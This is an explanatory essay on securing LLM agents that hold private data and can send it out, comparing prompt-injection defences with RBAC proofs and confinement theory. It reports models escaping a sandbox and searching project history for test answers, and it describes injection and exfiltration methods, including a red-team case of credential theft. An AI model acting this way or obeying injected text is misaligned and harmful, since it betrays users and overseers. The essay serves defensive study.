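# Can a language model with access to private data and outbound channels be secured by design?

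## What is the system, and what would "secured by design" mean?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. It cannot open a file or send a message on its own. Developers give it those powers by building an agent, which is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software carries out the tool calls the model proposes and returns the results to it. A tool call is a structured request for the software to do something, such as read a file or send an email. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary. That one request can lead the agent to search the user's email, retrieve messages and write to local storage.

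Many agents can both read private data and send information out of the system. People disagree about whether such an agent can be designed so that it cannot leak the data, or whether engineers can only make a leak unlikely.

### The agent loop

Take an email assistant with four tools. It can read the user's inbox, read a file of customer account records, send email, and fetch web pages. The user types: "Answer this morning's email from the supplier about the unpaid invoice." The software then works through these steps:

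1. It assembles the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at one time. At the start this holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the four tools, and the user's request.
2. The model processes that text and produces a tool call, in this case a request to read the morning's messages.
3. The software parses the request and executes it on the mail server, with the user's permissions.
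4. The software adds the result, including the full text of the messages, to the context window.
5. The model runs again on the longer text and proposes the next call, perhaps to look up the invoice in the account file and then to send a reply. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary answer instead of a tool call.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an overview for software engineers, compares the process to the growth of a single document. The user, the model and each tool result all add text to it. The software may wrap a tool result in a notice that it is "for information only", but the notice is also just text in the document, and nothing guarantees that the model will heed it.

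The model does not contact the mail server itself. All its actions on the outside world go through step 3, where ordinary code executes or blocks each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces at this point: file access, command execution, network communication and changes to stored state. The context window has no comparable boundary. The operator's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

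### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits that missing boundary. Instructions in content the model reads change what the model does. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. A stranger with no technical access can attack the email assistant by sending the user a message that asks the assistant to read the account file and mail it to an outside address. When the assistant retrieves the message during its normal work, the model may propose those two calls on the next pass through the loop.

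*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct injection, where the user's own input overrides the system prompt, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in third-party data that a tool retrieves. *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* (Ho, Microsoft) equates direct injection with jailbreaking, as when someone gets a customer-service tool to produce offensive content. Indirect injection matters more for theft of the user's own data, because the attacker is usually someone other than the user.

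Users can unknowingly give an agent an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and post the contents to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that compare the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, because the instruction came from the user. So "untrusted content" has to mean text or images that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered, however it enters the context window.

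Willison objects to relying on training models to ignore instructions found in content, because models cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from and an attacker can phrase one in endless ways. Christodorescu and colleagues add that users often want the agent to follow instructions it finds. An agent learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation, and an agent summarising one software issue may discover that it depends on another and sensibly decide to summarise both. A model that ignored all such text would be safe from injection but of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a legitimate change of plan from an attack by the origin of the text that prompted it and by how far the change goes.

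### The lethal trifecta

In a June 2025 post, Willison says an agent is exposed to data theft through prompt injection if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta and lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

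The email assistant has all three, and some of its tools provide more than one. The inbox holds private correspondence, and any stranger can add text to it by sending an email. Fetching a web page brings in untrusted content and is also an outbound channel (a route by which information can leave the system), because the requested address can carry data to whoever runs the server.

Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents an outside attacker from stealing private data. If the assistant reads untrusted content and can send email but has no private data, the attacker can steer it but gets nothing worth stealing. If it has private data and reads untrusted content but can't send anything out, the data stays where it is. If it has private data and can send it out but reads nothing an outsider could have written, an outsider has no way to influence how it uses that access.

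An assistant can leak private data without an attacker. It may pick the wrong "David" from the address book, or send a supplier the whole account file when one line would do. Agents also do surprising things in pursuit of legitimate goals. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) to finish a task, and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company therefore counts "model misbehavior", a harmful action that no one asked for, as a separate risk from outside attack and misuse by the user.

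It therefore matters which of the three capabilities is removed. Removing untrusted content stops outsiders from manipulating the model into leaking data, but the model can still leak data by mistake. Removing the private data or closing every outbound channel prevents leaks to the outside, whatever their cause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adopts the broader aim of preventing prohibited actions and information flows, whether they result from manipulation, error or a misaligned objective.

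### The argument that security can only be probabilistic

The blog post *Securing Agentic AI Is a Probabilistic Problem* makes the pessimistic case that a language model with access to data and a way to send it out can be secured only in a probabilistic sense. An attacker can induce the model to leak the data, and nobody can prove in advance what the model will do. The post contrasts such a system with role-based access control, the long-established scheme in which a person's role determines what that person may open or change. That scheme can be proved correct because it is deterministic.

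Christodorescu and colleagues give a scholarly version. Security engineers try to rest a guarantee on a small trusted computing base, meaning the components whose correct working the guarantee depends on. One example is a processor feature that prevents the machine from executing anything stored in memory marked as data. It works every time, so other defences can rely on it. When the language model is part of the trusted base, they see three problems:

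- A model that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves the other 1% for attackers to exploit.
- Nobody can formally verify that a model will always enforce a policy, as engineers can for some conventional components.
- Models compute over continuous numerical representations, which lets attackers use search and optimisation to find inputs that look harmless and cause violations.

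They consider provable defences on such a base "a challenging—perhaps impossible—task".

Developers also support the premise about unpredictability. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* contrasts traditional software, which follows predetermined code paths, with agents, which generate their actions from context and goals, so that the files and web pages they process can influence their behaviour. But the conclusion about the whole system follows from this premise about the model only if the privacy of the account file depends on the model behaving well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects that condition. It places the model outside the trusted base and assumes nothing about its behaviour, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The software at the action boundary then has to provide the guarantee. The argument from unpredictability does not settle the harder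 question of whether that software can protect the account file and still let the assistant answer the supplier.

### Three meanings of "secure"

People who disagree about agent security are often making claims of different strength. Microsoft (2025), for instance, describes a defence that hardens system prompts, detects attacks, limits their impact, and deterministically blocks known methods of exfiltration (the removal of data by an attacker). These measures support three separate claims.

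**Attacks rarely succeed.** This claim is about frequency and rests on testing. Anthropic reports that on one red-teaming benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed. The gap between those figures is the claim's main weakness, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1% and 100 attempts, the chance is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a guide, but it explains why Willison, in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, calls 99% a failing grade in application security.

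**Damage is bounded.** The designer accepts that the agent may go wrong and limits what it can reach. Anthropic uses the term "blast radius" for the amount of harm a failure could do. If the email assistant can read only one customer's records, a successful attacker gets only those records. The limit may be guaranteed, but data within it can still leak.

A system is "secured by design" if a stated forbidden outcome cannot occur however the model behaves, given stated assumptions about the software around it. For the assistant, that outcome might be content from the account file reaching an address outside the company. The system meets this definition however often the model proposes such an email, as long as the software always refuses to send it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise does not count a prohibited action as a violation if it is blocked before execution.

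The third claim is the strongest. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, such a guarantee depends on the policy (the explicit rules about which actions and flows are allowed), on the trusted components working correctly, and on every security-relevant action passing through the check. Even a correctly enforced policy may not capture what the user wanted. If the rule covers the account file but not the inbox, the assistant can forward the whole inbox to a stranger without breaking the rule.

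A guarantee against one outcome also does not cover others. An assistant that cannot send out the account file may still give the user a false summary because it followed instructions in a hostile email. And a guarantee means little unless we know how much legitimate work the agent can still do, because an agent could avoid leaks by doing nothing.

### How AgentDojo measures attacks and usefulness

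Much of the evidence on that trade-off comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has a set of user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and a set of injection tasks, which are goals an attacker might have, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The benchmark puts the attacker's text where a third party could plausibly have put it, for example in the body of an email.

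The first version had 97 user tasks. Pairing each with every injection task in the same setting gave 629 security cases, 240 of which came from the workspace's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks. The collection has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations, so results from different years may not cover the same cases.

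Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effect.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Ordinary code determines each result by inspecting the simulated accounts and mailboxes afterwards. The designers did not use a second language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. The benchmark is still in use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models from six providers across all four settings.

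An attack success rate can be low for reasons other than a good defence. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and the designers suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. One of the attacker's travel tasks never succeeded because the agent had to both book an expensive hotel and email out personal information, and it often did only one.

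The choice of attacks also matters. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) warns that fixed sets of attacks, which do not adapt to the defence under test, can give a false sense of security. Debenedetti and colleagues had the same worry and built the benchmark to let others add attacks. Even a perfect score is limited evidence. If the 629 cases were a random sample of future attacks, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of nearly 0.5%. Attackers do not choose their methods at random, so the true rate could be higher.

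A benchmark can support the claim that attacks rarely succeed, but it cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. Nor does a successful attack in a benchmark refute a guarantee by itself, because the policy may never have prohibited the attacker's goal. On usefulness, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) observes that agents with deterministic protections compare poorly with probabilistically defended ones when utility is the only measure. It proposes measuring autonomy too, because utility alone misses some of what deterministic protections provide.

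## What does a proof about role-based access control establish?

Engineers can prove properties of role-based access control, the blog post's example of a provable scheme. These properties concern who may perform which operation on which object, and proving them does not guarantee that the account file stays inside the company.

### The formal model

An organisation that grants permissions person by person has to revise them one at a time whenever someone changes jobs. With role-based access control, administrators instead attach permissions to roles, such as clerk or cashier, and then assign people to those roles. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, vendors began developing products based on its model in 1994, and a unified version became a national standard in 2004.

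Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, define the core of the model with sets and relations:

- There is a set of users, whom the definition takes to be human beings, and a set of roles, which are job functions.
- There is a set of permissions. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on an object, such as reading the account file.
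- The user assignment, UA, is a set of pairs (user, role). One user may hold many roles, and many users may hold the same role.
- The permission assignment, PA, is a set of pairs (permission, role), also many-to-many.
- A session belongs to one user, who activates some or all of the roles that UA gives them.

A function called CheckAccess then decides each request. For a session *s*, an operation *op* and an object *ob*:

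CheckAccess(*s*, *op*, *ob*) is true if and only if some role *r* is active in *s* and ((*op*, *ob*), *r*) ∈ PA.

Suppose the company with the email assistant has three employees and two roles. Ana and Ben are clerks, and Cara approves payments, so UA = {(Ana, Clerk), (Ben, Clerk), (Cara, Approver)}. The permission assignment is:

| Permission | Clerk | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| read the account file | yes | no |
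| send email | yes | yes |
| enter a payment | yes | no |
| approve a payment | no | yes |

Ana logs in, activates the Clerk role and asks to read the account file. The software finds that permission paired with Clerk in PA and grants the request. Cara logs in as Approver and asks to read the same file. The software refuses because none of her active roles carries the permission. If Ana had activated no role, the software would have refused her request too. The answer depends only on the session's active roles and PA, so the same request in the same state always gets the same answer.

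### Proving that the checker follows the rule

The most direct proof shows that the code behind CheckAccess returns "true" exactly when the definition does, for every session, operation and object. Ferraiolo and colleagues specified each function's required behaviour in mathematical notation so that evaluators could judge products against it. The proof is manageable because the rule amounts to a lookup in finite tables.

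Amazon's policy language Cedar is an example of a verified checker in commercial use. A Cedar policy permits or forbids certain requests, and administrators can express roles as groups of users. Amazon's engineers wrote a model of the decision procedure in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They proved that the procedure grants a request only if at least one permitting policy matches it and no forbidding policy does. They also proved that policies that pass Cedar's validator cannot cause certain kinds of error when they run.

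These theorems are about Cedar's Lean model, but customers run a separate program written in Rust. Engineers check that the two agree by giving both huge numbers of generated requests and comparing the answers. The match between the proved design and the running code has therefore been tested very thoroughly, but not proved. No theorem about Cedar establishes that a customer has written the right policies.

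A correct checker is also useless if requests can bypass it. In 1972 the computer scientist James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that a secure system needs to check every access against the policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) restates his three requirements: the system must invoke the monitor on every access, the monitor must be tamperproof, and it must be small enough to verify. The company would fail the first requirement if a nightly backup left a copy of the account file on an open drive. It would fail the second if Ana could edit PA. It would fail the third if the check were scattered through a million lines of accounting software, because nobody could establish that the check was correct, however good the rule.

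### Proving that duties stay separate

Other proofs concern the assignment of users to roles. Companies often want two people involved in a payment, so that fraud requires collusion. Ferraiolo and colleagues express this as a pair (*rs*, *n*), where *rs* is a set of roles and *n* is at least 2. No user may hold *n* or more of the roles in *rs*. For the company, the constraint is ({Clerk, Approver}, 2). It holds because the clerks are Ana and Ben and the only approver is Cara, so no one has both roles.

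To prove that a separation-of-duty constraint will always hold, an engineer shows that it holds at the start and that no administrative command can break it. By induction, it then holds in every state the system can reach. The standard supports the second step by requiring the command that assigns a user to a role to check the constraint first. The proof needs more care when senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. If an accounts receivable clerk may not also hold the billing role, the same restriction must apply to a supervisor who inherits the clerk's permissions. Otherwise, a clerk promoted to supervisor could also take the billing role.

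Dynamic separation of duty, a looser version, lets one person hold both roles but not activate them together. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a cashier who must close the cash drawer before acting as supervisor. Their formal definition restricts each session separately. If the company adopted only this version and made Ben an approver as well as a clerk, he could enter a payment in a morning session and approve it in an afternoon one without violating the constraint. A proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down, and here that property is too weak to stop one person from entering and approving the same payment.

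### Can a right ever reach a given user?

Permissions change as people join, leave and share files. An administrator wants to know whether a change made today could, through later changes, give someone a right they should never have. Computer scientists call this the safety question.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied access control in a very general model. They represent the state of a system as a matrix with a row for each subject (typically a running program) and a column for each object (typically a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the matrix. Each command may first test whether certain rights are present, and then carries out a short list of primitive operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command lets the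 owner of a file give a friend the right to read it.

A starting access matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands could add that right to a cell that did not already contain it. Owners can normally share their own files, so almost every system would be trivially unsafe by this definition. The analyst therefore first removes the subjects who could give the right away but are trusted not to.

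Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system of this kind. They did this by building a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of permissions. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape. Rights represent the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state, an ownership right links each cell to the next, and the commands imitate the machine's moves. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary machine will do so.

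In this construction at most one command can run at any moment, so the system is deterministic. Determinism alone therefore doesn't make an access control scheme provable.

The theorem rules out a universal method, but not proofs about individual systems or restricted families of them. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages, where no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people prove particular grammars unambiguous. They found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single primitive operation, though they called such systems "not terribly realistic". In such a system, a user could not create a file and become its owner in the same step. For systems that never create new subjects or objects, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable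 amount of memory. Every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, reported two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof about the single-operation systems, and corrected them without changing the main conclusions. Other models are much easier to analyse. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also in 1976, presented a specific system in which the time needed to decide safety grows in proportion to the system's size.

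### The safety question for roles

The question comes up again in role-based systems when several administrators share the work. Li and Tripunitara, in *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, far too many for one security officer to manage. When the officer delegates the power to assign roles, the bank needs to know what the delegates' combined changes could lead to.

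Li and Tripunitara model the whole system as a machine whose state changes when administrators act. An analyst can then ask whether an untrusted person could ever enter a role, or whether a role's members will always come from an approved list. For the two classes of administrative rules they examined, the analyst can answer these questions with efficient algorithms. Questions about containment, such as whether everyone who has access to the office will always be an employee, are the exception because both groups can change.

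Jha, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, analysed a widely influential scheme with richer rules. An administrator may assign a person to a role only if the person's existing roles meet some condition, and certain roles exclude each other. Even deciding whether one user can ever reach one role is PSPACE-complete in this scheme, a result that *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* also reports for this kind of administration. Jha and colleagues then tried restricting the rules. Some restricted versions stayed just as hard, others became NP-complete (easier, but still with no known efficient method), and two became solvable in polynomial time. The scheme in Oracle's database products falls into one of those two.

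The worked example is a bank where nobody may be both a loan officer and a cashier. Adam administers the loan officers, Andy the cashiers, and Alice the general employee role. If Alice and Adam do nothing improper, Bob, a loan officer, can't become a cashier. He would first have to leave the loan officers, and only Adam can remove him, so Andy can't make him a cashier alone. This is a proof, but it assumes that Adam behaves properly, which no algorithm has checked.

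Jha and colleagues describe the state of policy administration as "what you specify is what you get, but not necessarily what you want". Their methods narrow that gap by letting administrators test a policy's consequences before adopting it, but the tests only cover who holds which right.

### Leaking a file through two permitted actions

Suppose the company has proved that the checker follows the rule, that nobody can bypass or alter it, that clerks and approvers stay separate, and that Cara can never acquire the right to read the account file.

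Ana opens the account file, and CheckAccess returns "true" because clerks may read it. She pastes the contents into an email to Cara, and CheckAccess returns "true" again because clerks may send email. As the analysis showed, Cara can never get permission to read the file, but she now has a copy of its contents. Ana could have emailed them to a supplier or a journalist in the same way.

CheckAccess takes a session, an operation and an object. It has no input for what the email contains or where that text came from, so it cannot treat a message about lunch differently from one that holds the company's accounts. Harrison and colleagues deliberately left the same thing out of their model, which includes changes to the matrix but no general computation. They note that in a real system, the procedure for reading a file would contain code that passes the data to some other file or process. The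 model can show when a subject gains the right to read, but it does not track where the data goes afterwards.

Taking email away from clerks would stop the leak through email, but it would also stop clerks from answering suppliers. If the company instead put reading and emailing in separate roles and forbade a session to activate both, Ana could still read the file in one session, remember or write down what she needed, and send it in the next.

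### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the general difficulty before the safety question was formally answered. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, meaning a program that someone else wrote. Lampson assumes we know how to stop the service from opening files that the customer hasn't granted it. The problem is the data that the customer must hand over for the service to do its job. If the service gives wrong answers, the customer at least has the bad output as evidence, but if it secretly passes the data to the service's owner, the customer will usually never find out.

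Lampson lists ways this can happen. The service can write the data to a file that its owner can open, or send a message to another program. It can encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner must see. A service that can only read files can still leak data if the operating system refuses to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. The service signals a one or a zero by opening the file or leaving it closed, and the owner's program learns which by trying to write. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program can detect the signal in the machine's speed. Lampson sorts these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

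His proposed solution does not depend on inspecting the service. He writes that confinement is a constraint one can impose on a program while it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. He wants to confine any program, including a hostile one, which is the standard set earlier for "secured by design".

Total isolation would confine a program, since a program that remembers nothing between calls and contacts no other program can't leak data. Lampson considers that impractical, so he allows a confined program to call others as long as each of them is either trusted or confined as well. For the channels that must stay open, he proposes "masking", in which the caller rather than the service determines what goes into them. For instance, the caller would work out the bill from published prices, and the service could decline the job if its own figure differed. The operating system would have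 to enforce the same rule on the covert channels, perhaps by slowing the program down. Lampson concedes that this may take a lot of resources, and offers the less demanding alternative of limiting how fast data can leak. He also doubts that there is any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

The email assistant's outgoing mail is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. Full masking would require the user to determine both the recipient and the text of the reply to the supplier, which leaves the assistant little to do. Role-based access control avoids this dilemma only because it does not attempt confinement.

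### The Trojan horse

Ana leaked the file deliberately, but a Trojan horse can leak it without her knowledge. A Trojan horse is a program that does the job its user wants and also does something else.

Suppose Ana installs a tool that turns account records into invoices. She runs it in her own session, so it can read the account file and send email just as she can. If the tool's author added code that emails the file to an outside address, the checker allows both the read and the email. The 2001 standard doesn't prevent this, because it defines an operation as a program that carries out some function for the user, so whatever the tool does in Ana's session counts as her act. Preventing the theft requires a check that depends on where the message's contents came from, which is the purpose of information-flow control.

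An agent that runs with Ana's permissions poses the same risk as the invoice tool, even if its developer is honest. A stranger can use prompt injection to give it harmful instructions after Ana has started it.

### The checker and the subject

Every access control system has a checker, which decides requests, and subjects, which make them. Proofs about role-based access control cover the checker and the tables it consults. They don't cover subjects such as Ana, the invoice tool and the language model. The pessimistic argument depends on comparing the language model, a subject with no such proof, unfavorably with a checker that has one.

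The counterpart of CheckAccess in an agent is the software that decides whether to execute a tool call, and engineers can write that software as ordinary deterministic code. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) claim this kind of guarantee for the gate they propose and state that it does not cover the model's behaviour. They also acknowledge that a user with permission to send email can still send harmful content.

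The language model corresponds to Ana, a user whose behaviour nobody verified. The theory of access control does not try to predict what users will do. Harrison and colleagues leave the order of commands open because real accesses and changes of privilege "occur in an unpredictable order", so their safety property has to hold for every order. When a system depends on someone's good behaviour, analysts state that assumption and exclude the person from the analysis. Li and Tripunitara observe that any access control system has trusted users, who have the authority to cause a violation but whom the organisation trusts not to.

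By the blog post's standard, then, the company's accounts were only probabilistically secure even when a human clerk handled them under a perfectly verified role-based system. The proof never covered the outcome at issue in the post. So the model's unpredictability does not by itself put agents in a worse category than the systems they would join.

A proof about role-based access control doesn't show, however, that an agent can safely take over a clerk's role. Companies trust clerks for reasons outside the proof. Ana would probably find it odd if a supplier's email told her to send the whole account file to a stranger, and she could lose her job for doing it. An attacker also can't rehearse on a thousand copies of her. If the company gives her roles to an agent, every theorem about its access control remains true, but the company loses those other reasons for confidence. The checker then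 has to account for where data goes as well as who may open it, which is more than role-based access control was built to do.

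## Is non-determinism what rules out a proof about the model?

Engineers have no proof that the model never proposes to send the account file to an outsider. If they had one, the company could give the agent Ana's role without a stronger checker. Randomness is the least important reason they lack a proof, though the blog post that makes the pessimistic case gives it as the reason a proof is impossible.

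### Five properties that "unpredictable" can mean

People who call a language model non-deterministic or unpredictable may have any of these in mind:

- Random sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a tool call on the next.
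- Sensitivity to small changes of input. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, observe that slight changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour by a large and unpredictable amount.
- Lack of a specification. A proof compares what a program does with a statement of what it should do, and nobody has written that statement for "answer the supplier helpfully".
- Opacity of the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine the output. The developer can inspect every one of them and still not find a rule there about account files.
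- Absence of an enforced boundary between instructions and data, the gap that prompt injection exploits.

Sampling is the easiest source of non-determinism to remove, because the software can always take the most probable token instead. The model is then a fixed function from text to text, as deterministic as CheckAccess. This doesn't bring a proof any closer, because the proof would still have to cover every email a stranger could send. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>1000</sup> possible emails of just 200 tokens. Ordinary programs also have too many inputs to test one by one, but engineers can reason about their code instead. The model's weights have no comparable structure to reason about. Determinism even helps the attacker a little, since an email that works once will work every time in the same context.

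If sampling gives every token some chance of selection, however small, then every tool call has some chance too, so no one can prove that the model will never propose a particular call. An engineer could still hope to prove that the chance is tiny.

Mathematicians often prove such bounds for randomised algorithms. The Miller–Rabin test, which software uses to find large prime numbers for encryption keys, makes random choices and can wrongly pass a number that is not prime. For any odd number that is not prime, the chance of this error is at most 1/4 per round, so after 40 independent rounds it is at most 4<sup>−40</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. The bound holds even for a number that an adversary picked to fool the test, because the adversary does not control the random choices. A 1% attack success rate on a benchmark is much weaker than such a bound because it is an average over the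 attacks that testers tried, and the model may fail almost every time against a different email.

Sensitivity to small changes in the input doesn't prevent proof either. Changing one character of the input to a cryptographic hash function scrambles the whole output, yet engineers can prove that a program computes the function correctly because a published standard defines it exactly. Sensitivity does make testing less reliable, because a model that resisted the instructions in one email may follow those in another that differs by a few words.

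The missing specification is a more serious obstacle. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on a software issue saying the work is done, and then asks it to summarize the same issue. The agent needs to write in the comment box for the first request but not for the second, and nobody knows which permissions are right until the user types the request. Some narrow prohibitions are easy to specify, though, such as "no email to an address outside the company". For a rule like that, the obstacles to a proof about the model are opacity and the missing boundary. But ordinary code can check the rule when the model proposes an email, without any proof about the model.

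Christodorescu and colleagues raise three problems with the model that would all remain if the software switched sampling off, even though they mention sampling and call the model a "probabilistic" trusted computing base. The problems are the exploitable 1%, the lack of formal verification and the attacker's ability to search for harmful inputs. Without sampling, the 1% would be a share of inputs instead of a share of runs, and an attacker chooses the inputs.

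### Can training supply the missing boundary?

Bhattarai and Vu, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that it can't. They define command–data separation by three conditions. A trusted part of the system must classify each input as command or data by the channel it arrived through, not by its content. The system must be able to check this classification before executing anything, and attackers must not be able to alter it. No input classified as data may trigger an operation reserved for commands.

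Their theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. Trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in a single token stream.
2. The decision to treat a piece of text as command or data depends only on the tokens and the model's own computation. No trusted component outside the model verifies a tag that shows where the text came from.

They conclude that there is some text an attacker could write that has a non-zero probability of making the model treat untrusted content as a trusted instruction. They conclude the same about any learned filter that reads the same stream.

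The one-paragraph proof sketch starts from the premise that a content-based classifier is a rule of thumb about text the attacker controls. The attacker can imitate the markers that introduce the operator's rules, or keep adjusting a string until it crosses the model's learned boundary, so any learned boundary can be forged.

Part of this is true by definition. Bhattarai and Vu require an unforgeable classification to be independent of content, so a classifier that sees only content cannot meet the requirement. The claim that a working attack always exists is more substantial, and the sketch doesn't establish it. A model that had learned to treat all text as data and never act would be useless, but it would satisfy both assumptions, and no email could make it act. The proof must also assume that the model acts on some instructions, and that the attacker can produce a token stream identical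 to one in which the user really gave such an instruction. The theorem then follows directly, because the model has to respond to identical streams in the same way.

Software can prevent attackers from producing an identical stream by marking the user's turn with special tokens and refusing to generate those tokens from anyone else's text. The supplier's email then never looks exactly like a request from the user. But the model must also have learned to give the marker decisive weight for every possible email, and nobody can verify that it has. The company therefore has no guarantee, though this doesn't prove that an attack must exist.

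"Non-zero probability" is also too weak a condition to show that a system is insecure. A check of a secret 128-bit key depends only on content, and a guess succeeds with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>, but nobody considers the key insecure for that reason. The practical difference between the key and a learned boundary is how hard each is to break. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that depend on computational difficulty, but they don't count a defence as secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours.

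In a remark, Bhattarai and Vu limit the theorem in much the same way. They claim that training alone cannot provide a deterministic guarantee, which is why they place their own in a gate outside the model. They do not claim that every deployment will fall to an attack, or that trained defences never help. Their argument supports their claim well enough, but it gives no attack rate, cost or method for finding the attack, so those have to come from experiments.

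### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), takes a similar position in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He thinks the analogy between the two misleads experienced security staff, because SQL injection has a complete remedy. A parameterised query sends the command to the database separately from the text a visitor typed, so the database can never execute that text. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training it to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction between instructions and data on top of a technology that has none.

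David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair the classical version, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" because, he argues, nobody can remove the risk. He is more cautious in his summary, where he sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a remedy as complete as the one for SQL injection. He advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, and to avoid language models where they can't tolerate that risk.

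To protect the data, he wants designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to constrain the system with safeguards that are not language models. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the email assistant would lose access to the account file when it opened the supplier's message. This would stop the theft, but the assistant could no longer look up the invoice.

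### A definition of security that nobody can test

Cryptographers are used to handling randomness and hostile opponents together. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies cryptographic methods to an "AIOracle", which may be a chatbot, a classifier or an agent. Its learning phase turns data into a model, and its inference phase turns a prompt and context into a result. A predicate φ (a yes-or-no test) is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless for that prompt and context.

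The definition of security then has two parts. With no adversary present, the system is *p*-complete if its results satisfy φ with probability at least *p*, whatever efficient procedure supplies the prompts. In the security game, an adversary with stated powers, such as seeing the model and writing the context, tries to make the system produce a result that fails φ. The adversary's advantage is

Adv = Pr[the result fails φ] − (1 − *p*).

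The subtraction allows for errors the system would make anyway. If *p* is 98% and the adversary causes failure 5% of the time, the advantage is 3 percentage points. The system is secure to level ε if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε.

The definition is stated in terms of probabilities, so random sampling causes no difficulty. It also covers every efficient adversary, which no benchmark does. The difficulty is φ, which Villa and colleagues describe as not implementable. In their example, an assistant asked about the user's next meeting replies that it is the one after the current meeting. This answer is correct but useless, and they see no algorithm that could define usefulness in general. So nobody can measure a real assistant's score by running the game, let alone prove a bound on it.

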